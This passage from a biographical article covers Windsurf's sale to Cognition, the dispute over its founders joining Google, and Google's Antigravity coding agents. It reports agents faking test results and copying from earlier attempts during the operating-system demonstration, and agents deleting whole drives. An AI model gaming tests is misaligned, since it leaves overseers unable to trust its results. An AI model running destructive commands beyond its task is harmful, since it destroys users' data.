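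Cognition's reported price also suggests how much value Windsurf had lost. If the $250 million included the $100 million in cash, Cognition valued the rest of the business at about $150 million, or less than twice its annual revenue. OpenAI's offer was about 37 times the same revenue. Some of that gap exists because Windsurf negotiated the sale over a weekend and had few alternatives. But the gap is so wide that OpenAI must have mostly wanted to buy the people and their future work.

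### Cognition's purchase

Wang described the days after Google's announcement as the lowest point. "People were crying," he told Axios. After a weekend of negotiations, Cognition agreed to buy Windsurf's product, brand and intellectual property and to take on everyone Google had not hired. Wang said the staff applauded for several minutes when he told them.

Cognition said that every employee would benefit financially. According to VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition*, the company waived the one-year cliff and sped up vesting, so even the newest employees had something to gain. This addressed the worst feature of the Google deal. Cognition did not publish the amounts, so they cannot be compared with what the same people would have made from OpenAI.

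The purchase made sense for Cognition because it had an agent but no editor, and needed a sales team. Wang said the two companies' products and teams overlapped little.

About three weeks later, Cognition laid off 30 Windsurf employees, according to The Information, and offered buyouts to the rest. It expected those who stayed to work six days and 80 hours a week. Anyone who didn't want to could leave with nine months' pay and health insurance. Wang defended the offer as generous and honest about the culture, and expected the "vast majority" to stay. The severance was generous by the usual standards, but these employees had not chosen to join a company with an 80-hour week.

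### The argument over the founders

Venture capitalist Vinod Khosla called Windsurf and similar cases "really bad examples of founders leaving their teams behind" and said he would not work with Windsurf's founders again. Scott Wu, Cognition's chief executive, described an "unspoken covenant" that a founder goes down with the ship, according to NDTV's *Indian-Origin CEO Facing Backlash For Ditching Startup To Join Google*. Both men had some interest in the matter, since Khosla's firm was an early investor in OpenAI, the losing bidder, and Wu was trying to win the loyalty of the people Mohan had left.

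Their complaint doesn't depend on their motives, though. Startup employees often accept lower salaries in return for shares, expecting that the founders will get rich only if the shares pay off for everyone. Fortune's *The Windsurf and Scale deals underscore a fragile reality for startup employees* (2025) reported that people were angrier about Windsurf than about Meta's similar deal with the data company Scale AI, and worried about what it meant for this arrangement. If another company can pay a founder without buying the startup, employees' shares are a worse bet, and sensible candidates will ask for more cash instead.

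Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote that Mohan and his team "don't deserve to be dragged" and predicted that time would vindicate their decision (Negi, 2025, *Varun Mohan's Controversial Exit from Windsurf Sparks Backlash*).

The case for Mohan is stronger than Tan's brief defense. He had lost his buyer, Anthropic had shown how easily a supplier could damage the company, and Microsoft and the model makers were all building competing products. Turning Google down would have meant risking the value of everyone's shares in a very crowded market. A full acquisition by Google would have needed antitrust review, bringing months of the same kind of uncertainty that had just hurt the company. The deal he accepted repaid investors several times over and left Windsurf with cash, customers and full use of its own technology. Without these, Cognition would have had much less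 to buy.

This is a good argument for making a deal with Google, but a weaker one for how the money was divided. Including the remaining employees would have cost about 4% of the total, and the founders' own packages could probably have covered much of it. Mohan's defenders can point out that investors, and by one account the founders too, left about that much in the company, though it was left as working capital and the company might have failed if it had paid the money out. The most important unknown is whether Mohan expected Wang to find a buyer within days. If he did, the plan was rough on the staff for a weekend, but otherwise he was willing to accept the result that Cognition rescued them from.

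Mohan has said very little that would settle the dispute. In a joint statement on July 11, he and Chen said they were "excited to be joining Google DeepMind along with some of the Windsurf team". According to Negi, Mohan had not answered his critics by July 22. Neither founder responded to Temkin's questions for an article published on August 1.

### The response from regulators

Government critics were more concerned with competition than with employees' shares. On January 16, 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said the agency was beginning to examine whether companies used such deals to avoid merger review. Regulators had not yet undone any of them, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a separate concern that a large company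 might cripple a young competitor by hiring its key people, even without buying it.

On February 4 the Democratic senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to the FTC and the Justice Department that Google's deal with Windsurf, Meta's with Scale AI and NVIDIA's with the chip designer Groq were "de facto mergers". They asked the agencies to scrutinize such deals and to block or reverse any that broke antitrust law. The senators relied on a federal rule requiring regulators to disregard any device used to avoid merger notification and to judge a transaction by its substance.

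That rule would be hard to apply to Windsurf. Regulators would have to show that Google structured the deal to avoid review, and Google could respond that it only wanted some of the staff and a license. Harm to competition would also be difficult to prove, because Cognition kept selling Windsurf's editor in competition with Google. The senators' better argument is that the deal moved scarce talent from an independent company to one of the largest, which hurts competition even if the product survives.

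The senators mentioned federal inquiries into Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI, Amazon's with Adept and Google's 2024 deal with Character.AI, but none into Windsurf. In June 2026 Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the FTC had become better at spotting these deals before they closed, and was studying whether existing antitrust law was enough to address them.

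## Antigravity and his views at Google DeepMind

Mohan is a Director of Engineering at Google DeepMind and leads the Antigravity team, according to his Google Cloud speaker biography. Chen joined DeepMind at the same time, but his current role there is unclear.

Google launched Antigravity alongside its Gemini 3 Pro model on November 18, 2025, four months after hiring the two founders. Like Windsurf, it had an editor forked from VS Code, with an agent in the sidebar. It added a separate window called the Agent Manager, where a programmer could give work to several agents and check on them without looking at code.

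### How Antigravity works

In *Defying Gravity*, a conference talk from launch week, Kevin Hou (2025) explained Antigravity using small examples such as a flight-tracking app. After the user describes a feature, the agent researches the project and writes a plan, including any questions it needs answered. The user can comment on the plan much as they would on a Google Doc, but if the agent has no questions, it may start without waiting. It then edits the code, opens the app in a Chrome browser that it controls, types in a flight number and checks the page. Finally, it returns a written walkthrough and a recording of the browser session.

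Google calls these plans, walkthroughs and recordings "artifacts". Hou, who leads product engineering for Antigravity, argued that people had been supervising agents by scrolling through long logs of their reasoning, which doesn't work with ten agents running. A recording is quicker to check, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because it shows the feature working in the cases the agent chose to try. A reviewer who only watches the video won't see a security hole, or what happens when someone enters a flight that doesn't exist.

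The agent requests approval before running some terminal commands, and these requests collect in an inbox. The browser can use the programmer's own logins, so the agent can read their documents and bug reports. This gives it useful context, but a mistake can also affect things well outside the project folder.

Working inside DeepMind solved Mohan's problem with access to models. Windsurf had lost most of its access to Claude, whereas the Antigravity team had Gemini 3 a couple of months before the public did and could ask the researchers to fix its weaknesses. Chips were still scarce, though, and Antigravity ran out of capacity in its first week. Hou apologized for this from the stage.

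### Version 2.0 and Gemini 4

Google released Antigravity 2.0 at its I/O conference on May 19, 2026. The main product became a desktop app with no code editor, built around conversations with agents. Google kept the original editor as a separate program. It also released a command-line version and a kit for developers to build their own agents, according to Google's *Building the agentic future* (2026). All of them share one "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent.

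A project in the new app can cover several folders, each with its own permissions. Agents can also work in separate copies of the code so they don't overwrite each other's changes. CBINEWS's *上手Antigravity 2* (2026), a hands-on review, considered the choice of models the biggest limitation. Users could pick versions of Gemini, Claude or GPT, but could not connect a model they ran themselves.

On October 13 Google began releasing Gemini 4 Argon and built Antigravity into the Gemini app for Mac computers (Li, 2026, *Google Antigravity is now built into Gemini app for macOS*). Two days later the model started to reach Antigravity users on the AI Pro plan (Schoon, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is now rolling out to Google's Antigravity*). In November Google added a layout to Antigravity for research, writing and data work. *Google Adds a Knowledge Work Layout to Its Antigravity AI App* (EconoTimes, 2026)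 reported Google's statement that tens of thousands of its employees outside engineering used Antigravity each week.

### The operating system demonstration

Mohan's best-known moment at Google so far is his demonstration at I/O, where he said that agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a fairly cheap model, had built a working operating system in 12 hours. According to the transcript *Google’s New AI Built an Entire Operating System from Scratch*, he then tried to run the 1993 video game Doom on it and failed because the system had no video or keyboard drivers. He asked Antigravity to add them. The agent wrote over 100 lines of code while he showed the audience around the app, and the game then ran.

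*Google Antigravity Built an OS* (Google, 2026) reports that the project used 93 subagents (agents started by other agents) and 15,314 calls to the model. It processed about 2.6 billion tokens, which would have cost $916.92 at Google's public prices. The average call used roughly 170,000 tokens, more than five times the context window Mohan had in mind in 2023, when he thought models were "quite far" from writing whole pull requests. The average price was only about 35 cents per million tokens, so most of the tokens seem to have been text that the system had already processed and could reuse cheaply.

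One agent, the Orchestrator, divided the job into milestones and assigned them to other agents. Explorers worked out a strategy, Workers wrote the code, and Reviewers and Critics looked for faults. After starting a set number of subagents, the Orchestrator saved its notes to files and handed over to a new copy of itself before its context window filled up. A scheduled check restarted stuck agents. An Auditor looked for faked results, because when a task is too hard for a model, it will sometimes write code that passes the tests without doing the work.

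The Auditor was needed because the agents could cheat. The first complete build finished suspiciously fast, and the engineers found that the agents had copied from records of earlier attempts. Google says a fresh run, with safeguards against this, succeeded without copying.

The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash doesn’t just write code, it builds entire operating systems* (2026) called the result "a full OS". Google described it more modestly, saying that the system lacked sandboxing, hardware acceleration and support for decimal arithmetic, among other things, and that the code was not as good as experienced developers would write. Google also noted that undergraduates often build simple operating systems and that many examples are public, so the model had probably seen plenty of them in training. Partly for this reason, the team also had agents reproduce a small version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's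 program that learned board games by playing against itself.

The "single prompt" that Google says produced all this was only the user's request. Google's engineers also wrote many thousands of lines of instructions for the agents. The $917 excludes their time and the cost of failed attempts, and Google does not report how often the project succeeds. Google's post lists video and keyboard drivers in the original request, but the version Mohan used on stage lacked them, so he may have been using a different build.

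The demonstration showed that a cheap model, properly organized, could keep a large project on track for 12 hours, a task at which Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary software, where the requirements are vague and somebody has to maintain the result for years.

### A "massively depreciating asset"

In April 2026, a month before I/O, Mohan set out his current position in Kleiner Perkins' *Google DeepMind’s Vision for Agent-First Development* (2026). He said that anything built around a model is a "massively depreciating asset". He advised developers to ask whether the model will eventually do the same job itself, and said anyone betting that it won't is "probably on the wrong side of the equation". This claim, that the value goes into the model, is narrower than his 2025 remark about depreciating insights, which was advice to keep having new ones.

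Mohan now advises building for what the next model will do, nearly the reverse of his approach in 2023, when he chose products to suit what models could already do.

The operating system is some evidence for his view, since a newer model succeeded where an older one had failed. Much of the structure around the model made up for its weaknesses, such as its limited context and tendency to fake results, and a better model may not need that help. But Google has not reported what Gemini 3.5 Flash could do without the structure, so it is unclear from the demonstration how much of the success came from the model.

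His own product fits the theory awkwardly, because Google has built many features for it that should soon be worthless if he is right. By late November, *The complete guide to Google Antigravity* (Copes, 2026) had sections on rules, skills, hooks, plugins, subagents and automations. Mohan could reply that these features are worth having for the months they last, and that Google can afford to replace them because it also owns the model. A startup that relies on another company's models has much more to lose if his theory is correct.

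Some of this structure should also remain useful as models improve. Permissions, sandboxes and records of what an agent changed exist because people want control over what happens on their machines. A more capable model doesn't remove that need, and it can do more damage if someone gives it the wrong access.

### Handing real work to agents

Mohan's advice assumes that developers can hand whole tasks to agents, which is hard when some requirements are unwritten. In *Google Antigravity 2.0 Quietly Changes What It Means*, the developer Nizzad (2026) described giving agents a specification for a document-processing service. The first result looked fine but broke two unwritten requirements, one on file sizes and one on handling repeated requests. On the second try, Nizzad used a command that makes the agent ask questions first, and the output needed almost no changes.

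Antigravity can also use agents to review other agents' work. In Nizzad's test, the reviewing agent caught inconsistencies in the code but missed a mistake that required knowledge of the business to spot.

Mohan's claim is about the next model, so one developer's experience with a current one can't refute it. That experience does suggest his advice is risky for anyone who has to deliver reliable work today. Google seems to agree in practice. In November 2026, Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity’s /teamwork* presented results on open problems in mathematics, chemistry and computing, and stressed that human experts had collaborated on all of them.

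### Overlapping tools and usage limits

Antigravity is one of several Google products that write code. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google's developer platform team, told the journalist Sabrina Ortiz that Google AI Studio is for people who want an app without ever seeing its code, while Antigravity is for professionals who work on codebases of a million lines. Google has blurred this sensible distinction, since AI Studio runs on Antigravity's agent, and Antigravity is now also in the Gemini app and has a layout for people who don't program. Google removed one overlap by asking users of Gemini CLI, its older command-line tool, to move to Antigravity's. Nizzad gives the old tool's end date as June 18, 2026, less than a month after the announcement.

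The move annoyed people on the free plan. One wrote in *Feature Request*, a post on Google's developer forum, that Antigravity's subagents used up a limit of a million tokens per minute almost at once. This is believable, as the operating system project averaged about 3.6 million tokens per minute. Google warned people on its $200-a-month plan that a full team of agents could use up a week's allowance partway through their first task, and advised them to buy extra credits. It also introduced a $100 plan with five times the allowance of AI Pro.

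In early 2026, Google also blocked accounts that used Antigravity through outside tools. A fixed monthly price only works if most subscribers use less than they pay for, but automated tools can run all day.

Other complaints concern reliability. The CBINEWS reviewer lost a whole planning conversation when Google's service timed out. A forum post titled *Antigravity 2.0..... lackluster?* describes agents that lost track of complex tasks and repeated the same steps, with nothing in the software to stop them. The post is weak evidence because an AI agent seems to have written part of it, listing the tools it can use. Google responded to wider complaints about Gemini 3.5 Flash by releasing a new version that it said would last longer on hard tasks.

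### Deleted drives

The most serious complaint came nine days after launch. AI Incident Database's *Antigravity IDE* dates it to November 27, 2025, when a user known as Tassos M reported that Antigravity had erased an entire D: drive. Tassos had asked the agent to clear a project's cache, but it ran a delete command on the whole drive and then apologized at length.

The evidence comes from the user, but it includes the agent's messages and an 11-minute video. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Tassos had switched on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking, and accepted part of the blame. Most of the files were backed up elsewhere.

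TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* describes Tassos as a developer, while the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025) describes a photographer from Greece with no programming background. The difference matters because asking users to approve commands only helps if they can tell safe ones from dangerous ones. Windows Central pointed out that Google was advertising Antigravity to hobbyists as well as professionals.

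Mohan had warned of this danger in 2023 and recommended a sandbox, but he had also disliked having to approve every command in Windsurf. A sandbox is the better answer to both problems, because it can block a command that reaches outside the project without interrupting the user. Google (2026) advertised built-in terminal sandboxing for version 2.0.

That release may not have been enough. In another forum post, *CRITICAL BUG*, a user reported that an Antigravity agent had wiped the C: drive of a Windows laptop on July 21, 2026, two months after the release. Nobody has confirmed this account, and it is unclear whether the sandbox was on. Rival products have the same problem. In September 2026, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes.

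### Jobs, review and risk

Mohan has said little about how agents will affect programmers' jobs. He told Kleiner Perkins that a team has a maximum size and that "the productivity gains of AI need to outpace headcount". This sounds more like a manager's rule against hiring too fast than a prediction that programmers will lose their jobs. At I/O he stressed that more people could now build software, "even busy CEOs", and said that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had used Antigravity the week before to fix a bug. *How agents are reshaping software engineering*, an interview by Schneider (2026) that Google published on November 30, 2026, presents Mohan as explaining how agents and Gemini 4 are changing everyday engineering.

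His team has been more open about the problem of human review than about a solution. In its post on the operating system, the team asks whether agents that work alone will lead developers to test and verify less of what they ship, and how to prevent that. Nizzad considers this the biggest risk because convincing code that is slightly wrong is more likely to get past review than obvious nonsense. Mohan does not mention alignment or catastrophic risk from AI in his I/O keynote or in his remarks to Kleiner Perkins on models and team size.
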